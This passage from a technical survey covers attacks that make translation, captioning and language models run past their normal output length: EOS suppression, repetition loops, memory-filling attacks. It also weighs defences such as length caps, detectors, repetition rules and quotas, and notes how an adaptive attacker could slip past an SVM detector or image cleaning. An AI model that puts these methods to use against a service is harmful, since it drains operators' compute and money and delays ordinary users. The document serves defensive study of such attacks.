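| 0.01 | 0.02 | Never stops | 100 tokens |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | Stops at once | 100 tokens |

With p = 0.01, half of the sampled outputs end within 69 tokens, and only 0.7% continue past 500. The last row shows the opposite risk. Greedy decoding stops there even though the end token has a probability of only 1%, because every other token is less likely.

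Top-k and nucleus sampling lie between these two methods because they discard the least probable tokens before drawing. If EOS has a probability of 0.01 but ranks eleventh, a sampler that keeps the top ten tokens can't draw it.

### The theory of non-terminating output

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) worked out when generation can continue forever. Their definition of a recurrent language model includes transformers as well as recurrent networks.

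A model is consistent if it gives infinitely long outputs a total probability of zero. This holds whenever the model's hidden states stay within fixed bounds, which common techniques such as layer normalisation ensure. The scores of all tokens then stay within bounds too, so the probability of EOS never falls below some positive number ξ. The chance of still generating after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

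A consistent model is guaranteed to stop only if its decoder can choose any token. Welleck and colleagues call a decoder incomplete if it excludes part of the vocabulary at each step, as greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling all do. They prove that under such a decoder, even a consistent model can be certain to generate endlessly. Their proof constructs a small network that always gives EOS a negative score and every other token a positive one.

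For example, if a three-token vocabulary has scores of −0.5 for EOS and 0.5 for each of the other two tokens at every step, EOS has a probability of about 0.16. Plain sampling would stop after 6.4 tokens on average, but a sampler that keeps only the top two tokens would never stop.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, which leaves open whether trained models behave this way. To find out, Welleck and colleagues had two kinds of recurrent network continue Wikipedia sentences from their first ten tokens. They counted outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence:

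| Decoding method | Basic recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Nucleus sampling, top 20% of probability | 0.06% | 0.13% |

Under greedy decoding, GPT-2, a small transformer from OpenAI, failed to stop within 500 tokens on 37.91% of unaltered Wikipedia passages. For some models, an attacker therefore only has to make an existing fault more common. The 37.91% figure is hard to compare with the table because the token limit is lower.

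### A model that has to stop

Welleck and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to keep EOS among the candidates in top-k and nucleus sampling, however low it ranks. This guarantees that the output ends eventually, but an attack that pushes the probability of EOS down to one in a million could still produce a very long output. This fix also doesn't help greedy decoding.

The other fix changes how the model computes the probability of EOS:

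pₜ(EOS) = 1 − σ₀ × σ₁ × … × σₜ

Each σ is a number between 0 and 1 − ε that the network computes from its hidden state (ε here is a small constant, unrelated to perturbation size). Every new factor makes the product smaller, so the probability of EOS can only rise. Once it exceeds 50%, greedy decoding must choose it. The formula gives the latest step at which this can happen:

| ε | EOS exceeds 50% by step |
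|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.0025 | 277 |
| 0.001 | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 |

The experiments fit these numbers. With ε = 0.001, every output from the recurrent networks ended within 1,500 tokens, while with ε = 0.0001 a few did not. For GPT-2, where the limit was 500 tokens, the researchers needed ε = 0.0025.

The guarantee that generation ends by step 277 holds for any input, including an attacked one. An attack could still make a 12-token output 23 times as long before reaching that limit. The guarantee also rules out longer legitimate outputs, so in practice it is a length cap built into the model.

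The fix made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25 (lower is better). One likely reason is that the probability of EOS can never fall in the modified model. In an ordinary model, it can rise after a full stop in the middle of a paragraph and be very low again a word later.

### Why repetition reinforces itself

Many runaway outputs repeat the same text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition affects a language model's next prediction in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of randomly chosen tokens, wrote each one out 100 times in a row and fed the text to a model with 750 million parameters.

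When a sentence was repeated once, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probability rose with each further copy until it levelled off. The effect also appeared in random sentences, but it was stronger for sentences the model already gave a high probability, including those it generates under greedy decoding.

This can keep the model from choosing EOS. In a text that repeats one sentence, the word after each full stop is always the first word of that sentence. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.95, at most 0.05 remains for EOS, so greedy decoding won't choose it. Sampling can escape the loop more easily, but not if the repeated tokens are probable enough. For a 10-token sentence, a probability of 0.90 per token gives a 35% chance of another full copy, 0.99 gives 90% and 0.999 gives 99%. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that the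 effect stays strong under greedy decoding and is weaker under random sampling.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words earlier. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces repetitive output to repetition in the training data. In that study, GPT-2 no longer fell into endless loops when trained with a method that reduces its reliance on repeated words. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that more than one mechanism sustains repetition, so a single remedy may not stop every loop.

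A controlled experiment supports the idea that training data plays a role. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to navigate a simple graph. When one in 1,000 training examples was an endless loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it began to loop, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

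### Loops in recent reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues also tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on.

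The attacks suggest that looping can start when the right next step is hard to learn and a repetitive step is easy. Suppose the training data continue correctly 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct continuation from four others, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each of the five 14%. Going back to the start still has a 30% probability, which makes it the most likely step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

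Something similar could happen in a translation model. An odd word in the source might make the next token hard to predict, spreading probability over many tokens while a copied phrase keeps its share. This would fit the finding that disturbing a captioner's choice of words lengthens captions even when the attack doesn't target EOS. But no attack experiment has tested this explanation, and mathematics problems differ from translation because the model has to work out the answer as it writes.

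Raising the temperature reduced looping without removing its cause. In the graph task, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the training data perfectly. Several models trained only to follow instructions, without the long reasoning chains, looped very little.

### What the attack experiments measured

The attack papers mainly measured how long outputs became, not how the probability or rank of EOS changed during generation. Feng and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the other tokens postpones EOS, but they don't track either value through an attacked translation. Chen and colleagues report EOS probabilities for one caption, but only before the attack.

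The decoders in Chen and colleagues' captioning models carry forward a summary of all the earlier tokens. Their description of captioning as a Markov process, in which the next token depends only on the previous token and the image, is therefore too simple. It also can't explain self-reinforcement, because if only the previous token and the image mattered, the tenth copy of a sentence would be no more likely to continue than the first.

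Fu and colleagues came closer to measuring the mechanism, since they recorded the probability of EOS after different parts of speech. Their evidence on loops is weaker. They mixed ordinary and loop-inducing images in batches of 20 and found that as the share of loop-inducing images rose, hidden states became smaller and less varied, while outputs became longer and more repetitive. These batch averages would shift even if small hidden states were only a by-product of looping. Their ablation is better evidence because shrinking the hidden states lengthened outputs, though it doesn't show that loops were the reason.

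A simple test could separate the effect of the input from the effect of the text already written. Researchers could give the model the original sentence and the first 50 tokens of a runaway translation, then let it continue. If it still failed to stop, the attack would only need to start the runaway, and repetition would be enough to sustain it. If it soon stopped, the edited input must have been suppressing EOS throughout.

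### Runaway translations without an attacker

Translation researchers have studied the same fault as a kind of hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an oscillatory hallucination as a translation that loses its connection to the source and repeats a sequence of words. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data can cause such translations.

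Hallucinated translations are rare in ordinary use. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, translated nearly half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. On average, ALMA-7B-R, a translator built on a large language model, hallucinated on 0.127% of them, and NLLB-3.3B, a conventional encoder-decoder model, on 1.743%. Chinese alone accounted for 93% of NLLB's cases, so the averages exaggerate the gap between the models for the other four languages.

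Between 58% and 86% of ALMA's hallucinations were oscillatory, depending on the language. In German, that was about 30 sentences, or roughly one in 16,000. A translation counts as oscillatory if its most repeated four-word sequence occurs a few more times than the source's does, so many of these translations may have stopped long before reaching a length cap.

The sentences that caused hallucinations differed by target language. ALMA hallucinated on 2,178 sentences when translating into Chinese, but at most 17 of them also caused hallucinations in any one of the other four languages. Quotation marks made hallucination significantly more likely in Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not in German or Icelandic. An input apparently causes problems only for a particular model and target language, which may be why attackers need to test so many edits on the model they are attacking.

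A low rate of runaway outputs is also poor evidence of safety, because an attacker can search for the few edits that trigger them. Tang and colleagues cut ALMA's hallucination rate to 0.005% by training it to prefer good translations over its own hallucinated ones, but they measured this on ordinary news sentences.

Newer translation systems still produce loops. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe problems they see at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, including a large language model output that repeated the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") more than a hundred times. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) lists a case in which Google's translation service repeated a single character when translating a sentence that began with a stutter.

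Language models also add text in ways that older translation systems didn't. Vasileva and Sim found refusals, introductory phrases such as "Translation into Italian:" and explanations of the translation. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model produced an explanation that no translation was needed, followed by a translation. Such additions usually end by themselves, so they waste less computing time than a loop, but they are harder to detect because they are fluent.

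### The empty translation

The opposite failure, favoring output that is too short, is even more common, although ordinary decoders hide it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the translation to which a model gives the highest total probability. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, that German translation was empty, containing only EOS.

Exhaustive search was possible because each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1. Once a partial translation is less probable than a complete one already found, all its continuations are too, so the search can drop it.

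This result also comes from multiplying token probabilities. If each token of a correct 40-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013. A model that gives EOS a probability of only 0.0002 at the first step assigns the empty translation a higher probability. Greedy decoding never finds the empty translation, because some ordinary word is far more probable than EOS at the first step. For almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty.

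Exact search lowered the BLEU score to 2.1, from 30.3 with a ten-candidate beam search. A larger and better model still gave the highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source didn't solve the problem, because many of the top-scoring translations were then only slightly longer than this minimum. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty translation ranks first and the best translation ranks tenth.

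The same model can produce both empty translations and runaways. Each added token lowers the total probability, which favours short outputs when a search compares whole translations. Greedy decoding compares only candidates for the next token, so it can choose another token over EOS at every step and produce a long output with a lower total probability than a short one. In both cases the model has no reliable estimate of how long the translation should be.

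### Correcting the score for length

Beam search partly compares whole candidates, so it has some of the same bias towards short outputs. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows BLEU peaking at ten candidates and then falling as the translations become too short. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) argues that the falling scores and the short translations have the same cause, and finds that adding a fixed reward for each word almost eliminates the harm from wide beams.

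Length normalisation divides a candidate's log-probability by its length, or by a gentler function such as

((5 + n) / 6)^α

where n is the number of tokens and α is often around 0.6. The aim is to stop a full translation from losing to a truncated one merely because it has more tokens. Here are three invented candidates, the third of which repeats a phrase with a probability of 0.99 per token:

| Candidate | Tokens | Log-probability | Divided by length | Gentler version, α = 0.6 |
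|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated translation | 5 | −2.0 | −0.40 | −1.47 |
| Full translation | 12 | −2.7 | −0.23 | −1.45 |
| Full translation, then a loop | 500 | −7.6 | −0.02 | −0.53 |

Scores closer to zero are better. Without normalisation, the truncated translation scores best. With either form of normalisation, the full translation scores better than the truncated one, but the loop scores better still because its repeated tokens are so predictable that they improve the average. A word reward can have the same effect.

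Length normalisation can only favour a loop if the search continues after the full translation has finished, and many programs stop soon after that. No attack paper tests whether normalisation makes slowdowns worse. Stahlberg and Byrne found that it brought translations from exact search back to roughly the right length, with a BLEU score of 36.4 against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. But their search covered a limited range of lengths, such as up to 1.2 times the source length, so it couldn't have found a 500-token loop.

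A coverage penalty addresses missing content more directly. For each source word, the decoder adds up the attention that the word has received from all the output tokens. It then adds to the score

β × Σ log(min(attention received, 1)), summed over the source words

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A source word with a total of 0.2 costs 1.61β, which discourages the decoder from skipping it. A word with a total of 1 costs nothing, and neither does a word with a total of 40, because the formula ignores anything above 1. The penalty therefore works against translations that leave something out and does nothing to discourage translating the same word forty times.

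### Giving the model a length

Some translation and summarisation models receive a target length with the text, such as the label "short" or a count of the tokens remaining. If the model still ends its output by generating EOS, the target is just another input that affects the probability of EOS, and an attack could try to override the target.

Current language models don't follow length instructions reliably even without an attack. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark in English and Chinese, found that models usually follow instructions for short outputs but are less reliable with long ones, and that their Chinese outputs tend to be too long. An instruction to keep a translation under 50 words may help in ordinary use, but it can't guarantee that the model stops.

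A typical non-autoregressive translation model predicts the number of output tokens from the encoded source, then fills all the positions at once, sometimes revising them in a fixed number of further passes. It doesn't rely on EOS to stop, so a missed EOS can't make it generate for too long, but an attacker could try to raise the predicted length.

This would probably slow the model much less. If an edit raised the predicted length from 12 tokens to 200, the decoder would fill 200 positions in the same number of passes, whereas an ordinary translator would need 188 extra decoder calls, one after another. On a GPU with spare capacity, the response time might hardly change. The amount of computation would still grow about 17-fold or more, so energy use could rise more than latency.

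The closest published test is the TTSlow attack on VITS, a speech synthesiser with no stopping decision. The attack still lengthened the speech, so the weakness was in the duration predictor instead. Without running times for VITS, it is unclear how much such an attack slows synthesis.

Fixing the length by a rule would also remove the predictor. The speech recognisers that SlothSpeech could not attack work this way, because the duration of the recording determines how many steps they take. Translation has no equally tight rule. In United Nations documents, Feng and colleagues found ratios between source and target length from 0.5 to 3 for French and English, and from 0.62 to 13.75 for Chinese and Russian. A rule that allowed enough length for the most extreme sentences would leave much of it unused on ordinary ones. A parallel decoder would do that extra computation on every input, though,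 so an attacker could add little.

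## Length caps, detectors and other defences

The simplest defence is a lower length cap. It limits the output for any input, but it also cuts off ordinary translations that exceed it. Chen and colleagues reject lower caps for that reason. Their figures rule out very low caps, but not caps well below the usual 512.

### How long real translations are

Chen and colleagues measured sentence lengths in MultiUN, a collection of translated United Nations documents. They published figures for five language pairs, each with about 10 to 13 million sentence pairs:

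| Language pair | Median length | 90% quantile | Maximum | Smallest ratio | Median ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 24 | 52 | 97 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Chinese–English | 41 | 87 | 179 | 0.90 | 1.83 | 8.26 |
| Chinese–Spanish | 40 | 87 | 176 | 0.75 | 1.57 | 8.50 |
| Chinese–French | 41 | 88 | 178 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 8.29 |
| Chinese–Russian | 42 | 90 | 180 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 13.75 |

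They note that a cap of 42 would leave at least half of the Chinese to Russian translations incomplete, but this is only because 42 is the median. The maximum in the same row is 180. If these are token counts, a cap of 200 wouldn't cut off any translation in the table, and it would reduce the longest possible output by 61%, from 512 tokens to 200. Feng and colleagues reprinted the table and the argument two years later without considering a cap of this size.

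A lower cap would also have weakened the attack. After three token edits, the H-NLP model's translations averaged 40 times their normal length. If nearly all of these reached the 512-token cap, normal translations averaged about 13 tokens. A cap of 200 would then have limited the attacked translations to about 15 times the normal length.

### What the table counts

Chen and colleagues don't give the unit of length, and the lengths may not be those of the translations. The median barely changes between English, Spanish, French and Russian, although these languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. The four Chinese rows probably contain much the same Chinese sentences, so a nearly constant median would make more sense if the lengths were those of the Chinese sentences.

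The lengths are probably in Chinese characters (or French words in the first row), and the ratios are probably source length divided by target length. Dividing each median length by the median ratio gives about 22 for English, 25 for Spanish and French, and 19 for Russian. Those are believable word counts, since Russian has no articles and Spanish and French usually need more words than English. The French–English row also gives 22 for English.

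The choice of cap depends on which reading is right. If a Russian word takes two tokens on average, the longest Chinese–Russian entry would need roughly this many:

| What the 180 counts | Russian tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Russian tokens | 180 |
| Russian words | 360 |
| Chinese characters, at the median ratio | 160 |

A cap of 200 would be too low under the second reading, but a cap of 400 would still be below 512.

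The maximum is also doubtful, because the longest of 13 million United Nations sentences would normally have far more than 97 words. The table labels its lowest ratios "1% (min)", although a 1% quantile isn't a minimum, so the column labelled "100% (max)" may hold the 99% quantile. In that case, about 96,000 of the Chinese–Russian pairs were longer than 180, and a cap of 200 would have cut off some of them. Engineers should therefore measure lengths in their own model's tokens before choosing a cap.

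### A cap that grows with the input

A fixed cap has to fit the longest sentence, so it leaves far too much room for a short one. Making the cap a multiple of the input length avoids this. The multiple needed to fit every pair in the table depends on which way round the ratios are:

| Language pair | If target ÷ source | If source ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| French–English | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Chinese–English | 8.26 | 1.11 |
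| Chinese–Spanish | 8.50 | 1.33 |
| Chinese–French | 8.29 | 1.35 |
| Chinese–Russian | 13.75 | 1.61 |

The last column is 1 divided by the smallest ratio. For a 12-word French sentence, the cap would be 36 or 24 English words. For 12 units of Chinese, the cap would be 165 units of Russian under the first reading and about 19 words, or roughly 40 tokens, under the second.

Very short sentences can have extreme ratios, so a small fixed allowance is better than a high multiple for every sentence. An engineer might set

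cap = min(200, 10 + 3m)

where m is the number of input tokens. A 12-token sentence then has a cap of 46. If its normal translation also has 12 tokens, an attack can make it at most 3.8 times as long, compared with 43 times under a cap of 512. These constants are only an illustration.

An attacker who knows this rule can try to raise m. The typing error that splits "Athazagoraphobia" into seven tokens instead of four would raise the cap by nine. Basing the cap on characters instead of tokens would remove most of that gain. The speech synthesiser SpeechT5 already caps its output this way.

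An image has no comparable length, so a captioning model needs a fixed cap that suits the kind of description the user wants. A translation model could also base its cap on a predicted length. *Predicting and Using Target Length in Neural Machine Translation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) computes such a prediction from the encoder's output, but an attacker could try to raise the predicted length.

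Caps have an advantage over methods that try to recognise attacks because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a cap doesn't classify inputs, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. A cap also limits attacks that tamper with the model itself. Flipping one to four bits in a language model's weights can stop it from producing the end-of-sequence token (EOS), but the output still ends at the cap.

A cap on each sentence doesn't limit the whole request. If a service splits a document into 100 sentences and allows 200 tokens for each, the document can still use 20,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local cap and still overload a system, so the service also needs a cap on the total for each request.

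### Limits on cost and time

*Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks* proposes a limit on the time or energy that each request may use. Disguising the input doesn't help the attacker, because the limit applies to the computation. But an ordinary user with an unusually demanding text gets an error instead of a partial translation, and the paper doesn't test how often that would happen.

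"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" proposes a limit on the energy a model can use per inference, which should be enough against attacks that drain batteries. It isn't enough when the answer has to arrive on time, as in a self-driving car's vision system. For such systems, the paper recommends designing for the slowest case and providing a fallback, such as slowing the car to a stop.

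Setting such a limit in seconds is awkward, even on a single machine, because an attack can make it cut off ordinary users. Suppose a long but legitimate translation takes 0.7 seconds on an idle server and the limit is 1 second. If an attack makes the server take 50% longer, the same translation takes 1.05 seconds and is cut off. A token cap avoids this problem because the number of tokens in a translation doesn't depend on how busy the server is.

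### A detector that reads the encoder's output

Chen and colleagues prefer to detect attacked sentences before the decoder starts. They use a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here learns a boundary between the encoder's outputs for normal sentences and its outputs for attacked ones. The translator runs the encoder anyway, so the detector added less than 1% to the normal running time.

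For each translator and edit type, the researchers took 1,000 ordinary sentences and 1,000 that NMTSloth had edited. They trained the SVM on 80% of them and tested it on the rest:

| Translator | Character edits | Token edits | Structure edits | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| AllenAI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| T5 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

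Some of these accuracies can't come from a single test. The test set for one edit type has 400 sentences (20% of 2,000), so a single mistake lowers accuracy to 99.75%. A score of 99.98% could be an average over many random splits, but the paper doesn't mention any. Feng and colleagues later trained the same kind of detector for nine models, with accuracies from 83.65% to 100%.

The AllenAI results suggest that the detector may recognise edited text rather than slow text. Token edits made AllenAI's translations only 25% longer on average, yet the detector identified every edited sentence in the test. If it was reacting to odd words, it might also reject ordinary typing errors that don't slow the model. Running the detector on the random typing errors from the main experiment could have checked this, but the test included only NMTSloth's edits and clean sentences.

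False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are attacks and the detector correctly classifies 98% of both attacks and ordinary requests. It catches 98 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 198 of the 9,900 ordinary requests, so two thirds of the rejected requests come from ordinary users. At 87% accuracy, it would reject 1,287 ordinary requests to catch 87 attacks. Decoding flagged requests with a lower length cap would do less harm than rejecting them.

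Neither team tested an attacker who knows about the detector. NMTSloth chooses from hundreds of edits, so an attacker with a copy of the SVM could discard every edit that it flags. We don't know how many slow edits would remain. In a related setting, Gu and colleagues describe an attack on reasoning models that got past an input detector 99.8% of the time, an output detector 98.7% and a combination of both 98.4%.

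### Blocking repetition and encouraging EOS

Many runaway outputs repeat themselves, so the decoder can check for repetition during generation. A common method prevents the model from repeating any sequence of n tokens already in the output. With n = 3, the model can generate a one-token word three times in a row but not a fourth, because the fourth would repeat the three-token sequence.

A rule against repetition doesn't force the model to stop. The output ends if the end-of-sequence (EOS) token is the next most likely choice after the rule removes the repeated word. Otherwise, the model continues with something else. The rule can also damage good translations, because a legal text may need to name the same committee many times. It does little against attacks that produce varied text, such as the joint image-and-prompt attack by Ni and colleagues, whose outputs contained almost no loops.

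Stopping after heavy repetition is less restrictive than forbidding all repetition. A translation system could end the output when one phrase occurs at least ten times more often than in the source. If a 10-token loop begins after 12 tokens, this rule stops it at about 112 tokens instead of 512. The decoder would still need a length cap, because an attacker could try to make the model vary the loop slightly each time.

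Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine a repetition check with limits for each user. Their system lowers a user's reputation score when the user's requests take unusually large amounts of time, memory or output. Users with lower scores wait longer in the queue and get a lower soft cap:

soft cap = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

S is the user's current score and S₀ is the score of a new user. L_min is twice the average output length, and L_max is the system's normal cap. With an average of 100 tokens and a normal cap of 2,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a cap of 200 + 0.5 × 1,800 = 1,100 tokens. Beyond this cap, the system raises the EOS token's score, and raises it further as tokens repeat.

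The printed formula for this last step is flawed because it can make EOS less likely when the EOS score is negative. It adds the repetition bonus to the score and multiplies the result by another term. For example, a score of −4 with a bonus of 1 and a multiplier of 2 becomes (−4 + 1) × 2 = −6. The code may differ from the formula, since the adjustment cut total processing time by about half in the experiments.

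Zhang and colleagues tested six language models against three existing attacks. In most tests, ordinary users' requests finished at more than four times the rate they did in a first-come, first-served queue. Without an attack, that rate changed by between −5% and +24% on five of the models. On the sixth, Llama70B, it fell by 40% and total processing time rose by 67%, although Zhang and colleagues describe performance as comparable. They simulated ten users on local servers and didn't test an attacker who adapts to the system. New users start with a full score, so such an attacker could keep opening new accounts.

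### Cleaning the input and retraining the model

A spelling checker could undo a character edit such as "undaerstand" before translation, but it wouldn't change a structure edit that replaces "understand" with "know". The checker might also wrongly change a rare surname. Another filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. This filter might catch "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?" but would probably miss a grammatical edit. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity filter worked against two of the three attacks but failed against AutoDoS.

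JPEG compression or added noise can disturb a carefully chosen perturbation to an image. Gu and colleagues found that such cleaning often removed nearly all the false detections created by attacks on object detectors, but those attackers hadn't prepared for it. In another experiment, small devices passed images to a server when they were unsure of the answer, and the attacker tried to make them pass on as many as possible. Once the attacker took the cleaning into account, all twelve cleaning methods failed and the devices passed on at least 99.8% of the attacked images. Gu and colleagues report no test of image cleaning against attacks that lengthen captions.

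Adversarial training adds attacked or altered examples to the training data. Its best results come from models that do tasks other than translation and captioning. One text classifier can stop at an early layer when it is confident, and an attack made it use 11.49 layers on average. Training it on sentences with about 20% of their words swapped or replaced lowered the average to between 6.1 and 6.4, its normal level, but also reduced its accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

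Developers could train a translation model on edited sentences paired with translations of normal length. This might make common typing errors less likely to cause long outputs, but an attacker could search the retrained model for new edits that delay the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Training can reduce the number of harmful edits, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum output length.

### What slow requests do to a whole service

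One slow translation costs a service little, so the damage depends on how many there are. Suppose that 1% of requests each need 28 times the normal number of decoder calls, which was H-NLP's average after one token edit. The average load is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 28 = 1.27

or 27% more than normal. A server that usually runs at 80% of its capacity would need 102%, so its queue would keep growing. If a lower cap reduced the factor from 28 to 15, the load would rise by only 14% and the server would reach 91%.

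*Energy-Latency Attacks* says that a defence must use less energy and computation than the attack it prevents. By the same sum, at this rate of attack, any check that runs on every request and adds more than 27% to the resources each request uses does more harm than the attack. The SVM easily passes this test, but rewriting every sentence with a large language model before translating it probably wouldn't.

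Batching can make the damage much worse. Servers process several requests together because a GPU can compute the next token for many of them at once. With static batching, the server waits for the longest output before it starts the next batch. If 1% of requests are attacks, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one. If ordinary translations take 12 steps and attacked ones take 336, the average batch takes 60 steps instead of 12. The server therefore takes about five times as long, although the attacks raise the total number of decoder steps, added up across requests, by only 27%.

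Continuous batching avoids this by giving an output's place in the batch to a new request as soon as that output ends. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and batches of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were attacks, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because the long outputs competed for access to the GPU's memory.

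This protection needs spare capacity. Wang, Fan and colleagues assume in their mathematical argument that the server isn't nearly full and has enough memory. Continuous batching doesn't remove the extra decoder calls, so the server in the earlier example would still fall behind at 102% of its capacity.

Memory can run out first, since the server stores intermediate results for every token of each request in progress. The server then has to refuse new requests or interrupt old ones and restore their data later. Wang, Fan and colleagues built an attack that keeps the memory almost full, which made other users wait up to 742 times as long for their first token. A small translator with a cap of 512 tokens stores much less per request than a large chat model, so it is probably harder to overload this way.

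### Quotas, prices and security guidance

A quota on requests counts a 12-token translation the same as a 512-token one. At 60 requests a minute, a user could generate 720 output tokens with the shorter translations or 30,720 with the longer ones. A quota on output tokens would limit the total regardless of the length of each translation.

Charging for output tokens also makes the attacker pay for the slowdown. Wang, Fan and colleagues use example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million requests with 12 input tokens each would cost $24 if the outputs also had 12 tokens, and $774 if they all reached 512. Microsoft charged for its translator by the input character, and under that pricing the longer outputs would cost the attacker nothing extra.

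But the attacker doesn't always pay for the long output. If someone posts an edited sentence on a website that translates its users' comments, the website's owner pays. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, calls attacks that run up such bills "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*.

Per-user quotas are also weak against someone with many accounts. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for the system in which devices pass images to a server. Adding a limit shared by all untrusted users cut the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also made the server refuse 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without accounts, up from 2.8%.

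OWASP recommends limits on input size, requests and queued work, as well as timeouts, monitoring and a plan for keeping part of the service running under heavy load. Input size limits do little against slowdown attacks. OWASP also advises developers to train models against hostile queries, but it cites no test showing that this keeps outputs short. It doesn't explicitly mention a cap on output tokens, though its advice to stop any single request from using excessive resources could include one.

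Another defence on the list is to reveal fewer token probabilities. This would block the full version of VLMInferSlow but not LLMEffiChecker's black-box search, which uses only output lengths. A request quota would slow that search but not prevent it. At 60 requests a minute, the 502 queries in the earlier five-word example would take a little over eight minutes, and the attacker could then reuse the edited sentence as often as the quota allowed.

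## How to compare efficiency robustness across tasks

A percentage increase is a poor guide to how much extra computation an attack causes, even when two models do the same task. In one example from Wang and colleagues, VLMInferSlow lengthened the GIT model's caption from 5 tokens to 37, an increase of 640%. In another, it lengthened Florence-2's description of a photograph from 68 tokens to 182, an increase of 168%. Florence-2 produced 114 extra tokens and GIT only 32, but GIT's percentage is higher because its normal caption was so short.

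Comparing captioning with translation adds a second problem, because the models also have different length caps.

### The highest possible score

Let n be a model's normal output length, A its length under attack and C its length cap. An attacked output can't be longer than C, so

I-Loops = (A − n) / n × 100% ≤ (C / n − 1) × 100%

The limit for some typical lengths and caps looks like this:

| Normal length | Cap of 60 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 512 |
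|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 1,100% | 3,900% | 10,140% |
| 10 tokens | 500% | 1,900% | 5,020% |
| 20 tokens | 200% | 900% | 2,460% |
| 40 tokens | 50% | 400% | 1,180% |

Some published results are exactly at this limit. Feng and colleagues report a maximum increase of 10,140% for one black-box edit on the H-NLP translator, which is the increase from 5 tokens to 512. The white-box maximum of 12,700% fits a 4-token translation that grows to 512 tokens. On the U-DL translator, which has a cap of 200 tokens, the maximum of 4,900% also fits a 4-token translation. The attack did equally well in the white-box H-NLP case and the U-DL case, since both translations reached their caps, but H-NLP's score is 2.6 times as high.

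A captioning model with a cap of 60 could match H-NLP's average of 2,698% only if its normal captions had about two tokens.

For averages over many inputs, the limit depends on whether the researchers calculated the increase in average length or averaged the increases for each input. Suppose two sentences normally have translations of 5 and 35 tokens, and both reach a cap of 200. The average length rises from 20 to 200, an increase of 900%. The separate increases are 3,900% and 471%, which average 2,186%, because the second method gives short sentences much more weight. Chen and colleagues define Loops as an average number of decoder calls, which suggests they used the first method, so the calculations below assume it.

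### What the published scores imply

Neither of Chen and colleagues' papers gives average output lengths, so what follows is inference from their tables. Turning the formula round gives an upper limit on the normal length:

n ≤ C / (1 + I-Loops / 100%)

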